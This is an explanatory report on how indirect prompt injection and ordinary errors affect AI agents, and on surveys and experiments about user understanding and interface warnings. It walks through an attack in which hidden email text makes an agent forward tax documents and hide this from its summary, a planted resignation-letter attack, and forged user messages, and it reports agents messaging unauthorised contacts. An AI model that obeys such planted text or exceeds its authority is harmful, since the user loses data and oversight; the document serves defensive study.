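# What users understand about AI errors and prompt injection in agents, and whether design can help

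## How agents go wrong and what a user would need to know

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, so that it can read data and take actions such as sending email, filling in forms or running commands. Unlike a chatbot, which only gives its user text, an agent carries out part of the work itself, often while logged in to the user's accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes these systems as a model combined with external tools, external data, memory and planning, meant to run without continuous human intervention.

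Agents go wrong either because they make a mistake of their own or because someone else's text redirects them. A user needs different knowledge to guard against each problem.

AI errors and prompt injection both arise in the same loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason about a plan. It then generates a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as an address and a message. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the running text from which the model generates everything. Then the loop starts again. A user who does not watch these steps sees only the request and the final answer.

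### Ordinary error

Language models invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading medical advice. No combination of current methods removes such failures entirely, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), a summary of the expert report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The summary adds that agents could make such failures more harmful because people have less opportunity to intervene before the harm happens. An agent may delete files with a wrong command before the user notices, whereas a false statement in a chat does harm only if someone believes it.

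Agents also misread what their users want. The six agencies describe an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates because they require a restart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured a more ordinary case, with no attacker involved. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked an agent to do an internal job that the user had authorised and to message an outside contact, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 messaged the outside contact in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. A clear instruction therefore helps a good deal with this kind of error, but the researchers point out that in practice people delegate casually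 and don't state the limits.

### Indirect prompt injection: the inbox example

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. It is called "indirect" because the manipulative prompt doesn't come from a user typing it into the system. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. If the agent reads its user's email, the attacker can do this by sending a message.

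OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser with a built-in agent, describes a hypothetical case. The version below adds some details.

1. The user asks the agent to go through the unread email and summarise the key points.
2. The agent calls the mail tool, which returns the text of every unread message. One of them comes from an attacker.
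3. That message contains a passage in white letters on a white background. It tells any AI assistant to find the user's tax documents, forward them to a certain address and leave this out of the summary.
4. The passage now stands in the model's context next to the user's request. The model generates a tool call that finds the documents and another that sends them.
5. The mail software executes both, since the agent is acting from the user's account.
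6. The model writes the summary. It is accurate, and the user reads it and gets on with the day.

OpenAI's version ends with the attacker receiving the tax documents. The normal-looking summary comes from *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026), a column by an executive at the security training company KnowBe4. Collard also cites EchoLeak, a flaw reported in AI productivity software that let hidden email instructions extract documents without a click from the user. An entry in a vulnerability register means that an attack was possible, but it doesn't show that anyone lost documents to it. Still, the six agencies describe the same pattern, in which an attacker takes data through a compromised agent, one whose output or actions the attacker has redirected, while the agent appears to work normally for its user.

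Some injections are easier to notice. OpenAI built an automated attacker to test its own browser agent, and one attack it found planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter and never wrote the reply. The missing reply might alert the user, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to let the agent finish the requested task. OpenAI designs its agent to ask for confirmation before it sends an email, so an approval prompt may appear between steps 4 and 5, and the outcome then depends on how the user answers it.

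### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly written site executes them. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the defence against SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A programmer can send commands and values to a database engine separately, and the engine will never execute a value. But a language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, including both the user's request and the attacker's email.

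Developers label parts of the context to mark what comes from the system and what comes from a tool, but Wang and colleagues note that the model still processes the whole as one sequence, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text. Developers also train models to give less weight to instructions inside retrieved content, or run a separate classifier over that content first. David C objects that all of these defences impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. They make a successful attack less likely but do not remove the vulnerability. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, none combined strong protection with full usefulness and speed.

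Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that even a perfect separation of data from instructions would not end prompt injection. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Nothing in it looks like a hijacking attempt, so the right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores everything outsiders write will also ignore real approvals. Their formal argument compares a legitimate request with one forged by an attacker, where the two look identical to the agent after all its checks. The agent must therefore act on both with the same probability *p*. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing either probability raises the other by the same amount.

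The paper acknowledges that its proof does not show such indistinguishable pairs will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. A signature that proves who sent a message would settle some cases, as would asking the user. The paper argues only that attackers can keep inventing new contexts and that each check covers some of them.

Their experiments offer some support for the argument. A second model wrote emails to trick an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 into sending a message when the user had only asked for something like a summary. The researchers' starting emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases. When the attacking model was given the assistant's standing instructions and up to three runs of fifteen attempts each, it succeeded in 96.7%, usually by forging an earlier message from the user. A real attacker might have neither the instructions nor so many attempts,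 but the first tailored email alone succeeded in 61.4% of cases.

Companies and agencies working on prompt injection now say publicly that they do not expect to eliminate it. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but was optimistic that it could keep reducing the risk. David C, writing for the NCSC the same month, saw a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise rejects the idea that Google could solve the problem once and move on. By July 2026, Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) described this as the prevailing view among security researchers. These statements mean only that the risk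 may never reach zero, which could be true even if attacks rarely succeeded.

### How common injections are

An April 2026 post by Google's threat intelligence teams gives some idea of the prompt injections that agents meet on the public web. The teams searched successive versions of Common Crawl, an archive that takes in two to three billion pages a month but leaves out most social media. They looked for typical phrases, had a model classify the matches, and then reviewed the results by hand. They mostly describe pranks, attempts to win favourable treatment in AI-written answers, and notices telling agents to keep away. The attempts at theft or destruction were mostly crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post gives no counts, so the rise could have started from a very small base.

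*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses, roughly half of the October 2025 archive. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed four fifths of these, many to protect their content or detect bots. Across this and two smaller sources, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so a person viewing the page would not have seen them. The researchers also tested whether models asked to summarise such pages followed the injected instructions. The highest rate was 8% of trials, for smaller models given plain text. When the input kept the structure of the page, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

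These low figures are consistent with the 96.7% above, because most injections on the web copy a few stock phrases and target no one in particular, while the laboratory attack was tailored to one assistant. Neither scan covers private email, the channel in the inbox example, and this report has no comparable count for it. The more serious attempts seem to be getting more practical. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found a web page with a fully specified PayPal payment, written for agents that can pay. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

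### Why access sets the damage

The PayPal text is harmless if the agent cannot make payments. David C's rule for judging the worst case is to imagine giving the attacker the agent's tools. The six agencies similarly say that the privileges an organisation gives an agent determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

In the inbox example, the theft works only if the agent can read mail from strangers, open the tax documents and send messages out. If it lacks any one of these abilities, the attack fails even if the model is fooled. The risk in browsers also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In 2026, a team at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with built-in agents and found that four opened ways around the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's information. The team carried out a working attack on one of the four, ChatGPT Atlas,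 and found the conditions for similar attacks in the other three. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. The least risky, Firefox AI Mode, could also do the least, so limiting access avoids relying on the user's vigilance but makes the agent less capable.

### What the user has to grasp

A user of an agent would therefore need to understand that the system makes mistakes, that text written by outsiders can steer it, and that the damage it can do depends on what it can access. A user can know that the system makes mistakes without knowing that outsiders can steer it. Someone who has learned that AI makes things up may well check the inbox summary against the emails and find it correct, but this check will not reveal the theft, which happened elsewhere. A long run of good results is also weak evidence of safety, because an attacker chooses when to attack.

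Researchers call the attitude a user ought to reach *trust calibration*: how far a person relies on a system should match how reliable it is in the case at hand. The idea comes from work on industrial automation, where designers wanted operators to know when to lean on their equipment. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that trust and reliance are different things in principle, although studies tend to measure both by what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) divides the possible failures into two, and each can be written as a probability:

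- over-reliance = P(accept | wrong), the share of the system's wrong outputs or actions that the user accepts;
- under-reliance = P(reject | right), the share of its right outputs or actions that the user rejects.

Take an agent that proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and four users with different habits.

| Habit | Wrong actions accepted (of 10) | Right actions rejected (of 90) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
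|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nine in ten, without looking | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Accepts half, without looking | 5 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Looks, and can often tell | 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first three users cannot tell a right action from a wrong one. They accept the same share *a* of both kinds, so over-reliance is *a*, under-reliance is 1 − *a*, and the two always add up to 1. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe the same dilemma for the agent. A warning that only makes people more suspicious moves them down the table from the first row towards the third, and the warning would look like a success in a study that recorded only over-reliance. The fourth user does better because they have some ability to tell right actions from wrong ones, and only that ability lowers one figure without raising the other.

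The rates do not measure how much harm each mistake does. If one of the ten wrong actions sends away a tax return, forty-five needless refusals may be acceptable to prevent it. A good deal of blanket distrust can be sensible with an agent that has access to a bank account, but it would waste time with one that sorts newsletters.

Readers of published figures also need to check what each percentage is a share of. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The rate of being misled rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person first reached a different answer from the AI's and then had to decide whether to switch. People who hand a task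 to an agent often form no answer of their own first, and in the inbox example the user never gets to decide about the tax documents. Unless the product shows such an action before it runs, the user in effect accepts it every time, however well calibrated their trust is.

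## Surveys and interviews: what people say they know

Someone who has never heard of prompt injection can still be fairly safe from it if they never give a chatbot other people's text or access to their accounts. Surveys can measure habits like these more easily than they can measure understanding. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) measured them in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024. It screened 3,270 adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 35.7% said they used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. After excluding careless responses, the study analysed 906 weekly users. Many used chatbots both at work and for leisure, so they appear in both columns below.

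| Reported behaviour | At work (601 users) | In leisure time (763 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads content they did not create | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Has given the chatbot access to another program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Does both | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Shares sensitive information | 22% | 24% |
| Never removes sensitive details before entering text | 18.8% | 25.8% |

The people who do both matter most here, because an indirect prompt injection works only if someone else's text reaches a model that can act. About one work user in eight did both. But Grosse and Ebert asked about the two habits separately, so some of these users may have pasted a colleague's report into one chatbot and connected their calendar to another. Only about 6% had connected their email, the channel in the inbox example.

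These figures predate the widespread use of agents, and the shares are probably higher now. They measure behaviour that could expose people to attacks, not how many people were attacked. Grosse and Ebert note that actual exploits seemed to be rare.

A little over a quarter of the users had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused to. They cited fun, curiosity about its limits, and wanting the information about equally often. These users have seen that clever wording can change what a model does, but they may not realise that a stranger's wording in an email can do the same to an agent.

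Grosse and Ebert found that only 35.8% of users knew that a company could use what they typed to train its models, and 14.1% knew that they could opt out. Companies describe this practice on their own help pages. Prompt injection is harder to explain and gets less publicity, so awareness of it is unlikely to be higher.

Neither self-rated technical skill nor concern about privacy predicted who uploaded other people's content. The only significant predictor of connecting programs at work was whether the employer allowed chatbots. That link may not mean much, since people with permission have more opportunity to connect programs, but neither result is evidence that worried or skilled users behave more cautiously.

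### Accuracy and checking

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults, and 48% said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in December 2022. The question measures familiarity, and people can hear a lot about AI without learning how it fails.

Doubt about accuracy is common even among AI users. In an older poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 36% of adults were at least somewhat confident that health information from chatbots is accurate, and 56% of AI users were not confident. People still use chatbots for medical advice: 20% of chatbot users did so in Pew's 2026 survey, as reported by The Next Web (2026). The most common use was searching for information, at 42%.

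The recent figures on checking come from companies with something to sell, so they deserve less weight than Pew's. F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, found in April that 29.9% of users said they regularly check a chatbot's answers, 34.6% sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. Yet 89.5% said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. A press release for a marketing firm, Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), reports that 17% of 2,127 US adults polled said they consistently check. "Regularly" and "consistently" are different standards, which may explain much of the gap.

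F-Secure attributes the gap between responsibility and checking to automation bias, the tendency to relax when a system's output looks fluent and confident, but its poll cannot establish that cause. Someone who sensibly checks tax advice but not a recipe would also choose "only sometimes".

None of these figures measures how many people have heard of prompt injection. The closest is from *New Shift AI Consumer Survey Finds AI Adoption Is Surging* (2026), a poll of over 1,400 people by the browser company Shift Browser, in which 44% worried about unauthorised AI actions. Some of them may have been thinking of an attacker, and others of an agent that misreads a request or a company that oversteps its permissions.

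### Where people think their data goes

Interviews can reveal what people imagine is happening, which researchers call a mental model. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 21 chatbot users in the United States, aged 18 to 62, whose jobs ranged from construction to software. Each participant started two hotel bookings with invented personal details, one through Google's Gemini and Google's own hotel service and the other through ChatGPT and an Expedia plugin. The researchers stopped each booking before it went through and asked the participant to draw where the information had travelled.

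For Gemini, the drawings fell into four types:

- Four people drew Gemini as the main actor, which consults Google and then finishes the booking.
- Four drew it as a window onto Google, which does the real work.
- Four treated Gemini and Google as one and the same.
- Nine left Google out as a company and drew Gemini sending their details straight to the hotel service.

For ChatGPT, all 21 left the parent company, OpenAI, out of their accounts of where the data went. Participants also trusted this arrangement more and worried less about it, although it involved a second company.

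Much of their trust in Gemini depended on how they saw Google. One man would not give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while a woman who was used to Google saw little to worry about. A company's reputation is a poor guide to the risk of prompt injection, though it may be a reasonable guide to what the company will do with a credit card number. An agent from a reputable company can still read an email from an attacker.

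One participant, an IT manager, drew information moving in both directions, with the hotel service returning results to Gemini and Gemini displaying them to him. His drawing is accurate but leaves out that the returned text can also affect what the model does next. Someone who thinks the chatbot only passes on search results has no reason to be suspicious of them.

The researchers had asked about privacy, however, so people naturally talked about where their own details went. Other interview studies have also started from privacy. *PrivWeb* (2025) asked users of agents that operate a screen how they thought the agents collected, shared and stored data. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) asked people who use chatbots for mental health where they thought their data was kept and for how long. Participants may know more about instructions reaching an agent from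 outside than these questions reveal.

### Who can give the system instructions

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) came closer to this question in *Who Controls the Conversation?*. They surveyed 109 users about system prompts, the developer's standing instructions, which take precedence over what the user types. 43.1% knew that such instructions exist, 45% suspected it and 11.9% were unaware. The general public would probably do worse, since 44% of the sample used AI at least daily and participants rated their own AI knowledge at 62 out of 100 on average. It is also easy to say you suspected something once a question has described it.

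Knowing that the developer also instructs the model is a useful start, because it shows users that their request is not the only instruction the model receives. But the developer is legitimate and has more authority than the user, whereas the sender of an email should have none. The study does not establish whether people realise that the sender can instruct the model anyway. Participants gave most weight to bias when considering the risks of system prompts. Another 16.5% saw no risks at all, and some of these argued that the AI "understands the prompts quite well". That confidence would be badly misplaced if it extended to the AI's ability to tell a real instruction from a planted one.

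### People who work with agents

Software practitioners have more experience with agents than most people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 practitioners recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and other social networks. Most of the interviewees used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

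In the survey, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood how their agents behave, but 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 respondents must therefore have said both. In the interviews, almost half described partial understanding or none, perhaps because it is easier to admit in conversation that something is unclear. One interviewee explained, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another could not tell what an agent's sub-agents (helpers that it starts itself) were doing or what instructions they were following.

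Practitioners judge requests largely by the damage an action could do. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access, while 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but agents also pick up injections by reading, and an agent that reads a poisoned page may already have other permissions. Two thirds were less willing to approve a request that did not fit the task. That habit might help them stop an agent from sending a resignation letter when it was asked to write an out-of-office reply, but it would help less against an attack that resembles the task.

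Many also set firm limits, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Anyone who keeps to that rule is safe from the theft in the inbox example but can't use an agent to read their email.

Some hobbyists also think in terms of access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses posts by users of OpenClaw, an agent that people install and configure themselves. Exposure to risk was the most frequent outcome (29.6%) in one group of 2,425 posts, which were largely about what the agent could reach. The exposure users described was the access they had granted at setup, not harm they had suffered. One ran the agent on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Another warned that the default settings left the control panel open to anyone who found its address. These users understood that an agent's access determines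 the damage it can do, but people who post about server settings are not typical users.

### Virus, hack or error

How people would classify a hijacked agent is still largely guesswork, but older research on home computers suggests some possibilities. Wash, cited in the drawing study by Wang and colleagues, identified eight folk models of security threats, four about viruses and four about hackers.

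Each idea would suggest a different response, and none fits the inbox example well. Someone who thinks of a virus might run a scan, but there is no malicious program to find. Changing a password might seem right to someone who thinks of a break-in, but the attacker never had the password. A person who mistakes the theft for an ordinary AI error might scold the agent and repeat the request while the attacker's email is still in the inbox.

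The nearest evidence concerns chatbots that manipulate their users. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants blamed the model, its designers or themselves, depending on how they explained the behaviour. Some attributed something like a mind to the system even though they knew it works by statistics. Blaming these parties is reasonable when the subject is manipulative design, but anyone who reasoned the same way about a hijacked agent would overlook the outsider who wrote the instructions.

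People may also not notice an attack at all. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants rated their willingness to delegate tasks before and after they watched agents under six kinds of attack. Their willingness did not change significantly for any of them. The paper suggests that participants may not have realised an attack had happened.

### What self-report can and cannot show

A poll that asked about prompt injection by name would measure whether people recognise the term. Some who recognise it may think it means the tricks that users type to get round a refusal. Others who have never heard the term may have seen an agent follow an instruction in a document, and so understand the problem better. A more informative poll would describe a situation, such as a stranger's email in an inbox that an agent reads, and ask what could happen and why.

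A correct survey answer would not show that the person acts on it. F-Secure's respondents overwhelmingly accepted responsibility for checking, but most did not say they checked regularly. Expertise does not guarantee that people notice an attack either. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of deception through agents, only 2.7% of 303 users correctly identified the deception, and domain experts were more susceptible than other users.

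People can also report only what they recognise. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who types "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" may not think of it as sharing sensitive information. Most people would also rather seem careful than careless, so admissions of carelessness are easier to believe than claims of care. Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, which is probably higher than the share who actually do. The figures for those who said they approve by default (20.6%) or had become less careful over time (33.6%) are more likely to be too low.

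## Experiments on AI mistakes: disclaimers, stated uncertainty and forced reflection

Unlike surveys, experiments can measure what people do with a wrong answer. Researchers choose tasks with known solutions, arrange for an AI system to give wrong advice on some of them, and record whether each person follows the advice. To test an interface feature, such as a warning, they show it to one randomly chosen group and not to another. Because they know which advice was wrong, they can measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

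In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used reasoning questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. In their first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

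People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly on questions where it had the right answer and 31.5% on questions where it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice, so their under-reliance (the share of right advice they didn't follow) was about 0.07 and their over-reliance (the share of wrong advice they followed) was 0.80. The two rates add up to 0.87, and they would add up to 1 for someone who could not tell right advice from wrong.

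Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI answer with hardly any scrutiny. Acceptance rates alone don't prove a lack of scrutiny, since a participant may have read the explanation and found it convincing. But people did not seem to notice when the chatbot had misled them. In a later experiment, where participants rated their confidence after every question, they were about as confident when the chatbot's answer was wrong as when it was right.

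### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes people's willingness to decline to answer when they are in doubt. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question unanswered.

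In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask an AI declined 3%. Three later experiments also scored accuracy, and among participants with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% right and those with AI got 9.2%. Average confidence, measured in only one experiment, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have answered correctly on their own.

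The researchers deliberately chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that was almost always wrong on these questions, so the 9% doesn't estimate how accurate people are with AI in general. Most of the experiments displayed the model's recorded wrong answers. The researchers wanted a bad adviser because, if the advice had usually been good, they could not have separated sensible delegation from undue deference. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

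This choice also limits what the result shows. Participants never learned which model they were using, and many had probably had good answers from chatbots before, so they had reason to trust this one at first. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

### Disclaimers and calls for distrust

Chatbots commonly display a warning that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a more forceful message. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images, either dividing abstract shapes into two types or judging whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They did this first alone and then, in a later session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI but was constructed by the researchers. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60%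 and 45% in three successive blocks, and then 90% again.

A neutral group read that the AI was very good at the task, that some errors might still occur, and that they should use its advice. A cautioned group also read that human intuition is a useful guide to errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The cautioned group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and rejected 14.9% of the right advice, compared with 46.0% and 14.1% in the neutral group. These differences are too small to count as an effect.

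Peters and Scharlau also used a finer measure from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two categories apart from any leaning towards one answer:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

For the pictures, *h* could be the share of fake images that a person correctly calls fake, and *f* the share of real images that they wrongly call fake. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of zero means guessing. Participants' average *d′* rose from 0.95 alone to 1.83 with advice. For someone who favours neither answer, that means going from about 68% correct to 82%.

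The advice improved *d′* by 0.89 in the neutral group and by 0.85 in the cautioned group. Wrong advice harmed the cautioned group's performance slightly less, though that difference could easily be chance. Correct advice also helped them less, and this difference was clearer. The call for scepticism therefore reduced over-reliance slightly at most, and it increased under-reliance. Only one of the four versions of the experiment (two kinds of image, each in a laboratory and online) showed any benefit.

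The neutral group had also read that errors might occur, so the experiment compares a strong warning with a mild one and cannot show that a short disclaimer has no effect.

Participants reported less trust and more distrust when the advice got worse, though the change wasn't clear until accuracy had fallen below 75%. When the advice improved again, their reported trust stayed low, but they performed as well with the advice as they had before the errors, so a survey at that point would have made them look more cautious than they were.

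Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had better results with warnings. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI whose errors all went in the same direction advised them on 60 pictures, and then they judged 25 without it.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read how often the AI was wrong (20%), another read how often it was right (80%), and a third read neither. Giving the error rate did more to stop students from following wrong suggestions than giving the accuracy rate. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias later, when they worked alone. In a second experiment, a general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced this later bias. A third experiment included people who had no AI help. They made fewer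 errors than people who had the AI, so the warning gave only partial protection.

The difference between the two studies may come from how easily people could check the advice. Anyone who looked at the tissue could see which colour was more common, and people did well on their own in earlier work with the same task, so a warning only had to make them look. Peters and Scharlau's participants were right about two thirds of the time unaided, so looking harder would often have left them unsure. If this explanation is right, a disclaimer helps most when the user can judge the answer but hasn't bothered to.

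The timing of a disclaimer may matter too. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown before a chat did not change attitudes to the answers. They also cite one by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance. Two studies with different tasks can't settle whether timing matters, and people may eventually stop reading a permanent disclaimer.

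### Uncertainty stated by the model

A general disclaimer applies equally to every answer, so it cannot show a user which answer to doubt. A model that expresses doubt about some answers could, provided that those answers are the wrong ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right and 10 are wrong, and that a user rejects every answer the model expresses doubt about and accepts the rest.

- If the model hedges on 7 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones, over-reliance is 0.3 and under-reliance is 0.1.
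- If it hedges on half of each, both rates are 0.5, the same as for a user who accepts half of the answers without looking.

Hedging helps only to the extent that the model hedges more often when it is wrong. A cautious tone in every reply would work like a disclaimer.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), people were less likely to over-rely on wrong answers when the text contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". The size of the benefit depended on the phrasing, so designers can't assume that an impersonal note about uncertain results will work as well as a first-person admission.

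The position paper *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends that developers build systems that express calibrated uncertainty (doubt that matches how often they are wrong). Current models may fall well short of this. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research that found they tend not to express uncertainty even when they lack the knowledge to answer. Shaw and Nave designed their chatbot to give its wrong answers confidently, so their 80% acceptance rate comes from people who saw no sign of uncertainty.

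### Explanations and sources

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people catch more of an AI's mistakes when it gives its reasons. They recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 people online, who judged whether a tutor's reply to a student was effective praise. Each participant completed 20 tasks with no AI, 20 with only a verdict from GPT-4, and 20 with each of three kinds of explanation: written reasons, highlighted words, or both. The AI's verdict was wrong in 4 of every 20 tasks.

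Without any AI, participants still made the same mistake as the AI on about 53% of the tasks that it got wrong. Counting all agreement as reliance would therefore exaggerate the AI's influence. When they saw the verdict, the figure rose to 71%, so the visible advice accounts for about 18 points. With written reasons, it was 77%. (These are averages across the two groups.)

Written reasons also reduced under-reliance, so people accepted more of the advice whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting did not have this effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both made tasks take longer. A task took about 11 seconds with written reasons and 6 with the verdict alone.

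The tutors followed less of the wrong advice than the online recruits did, but they also overrode more of the right advice and were slightly less accurate overall (71% against 75%). Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%, so that would be the better policy here if all mistakes were equally serious.

Clickable sources seem more useful than written explanations. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Welzel and Vincent also summarise, explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. A source gives the user something outside the system to compare the answer with. But models sometimes invent sources, and a link may reassure users who don't open it.

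Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a reason for the mixed results on explanations. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile. A paragraph of fluent reasoning may take as much effort to check as the original question. On this account, people may skip a check because they judge that it isn't worth the effort, rather than out of carelessness. That judgment is reasonable if the question is trivial but risky if they have misjudged the stakes.

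### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* designs require users to think before they can go on, rather than relying on them to check the AI's advice. The interface may ask for the user's own answer first, delay the advice, or show it only on request. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

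Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of forced reflection with AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that forced reflection reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose between designs by asking its users would therefore be likely to reject the most effective ones.

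Ghosh and colleagues applied the method to something closer to an agent. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. When participants asked for help, the system produced a step-by-step plan and a draft. All but a control group had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about how the result would change if a key step were different, and some about both.

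Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. Giving people both sets of questions appeared to be ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although those reduced over-reliance less. This is a milder version of the problem that Buçinca and colleagues found, because asking about assumptions did not increase mental effort.

Requiring people to ask for the AI's advice may not be enough to help. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third study, unpaid participants had to request the AI's answer, and they did so for 5.3 of the six questions on average, while the fourth study displayed it automatically. Participants in the third study declined to answer 2% of the questions and got 11% right, compared with 1% and 7% in the fourth. The two studies recruited different people, so the comparison is rough, but requiring a click clearly did not restore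 much caution. Shaw and Nave's participants who hardly ever consulted the chatbot did about as well as people without one, but this reflects the kind of people they were and doesn't show that a button would make others behave the same way.

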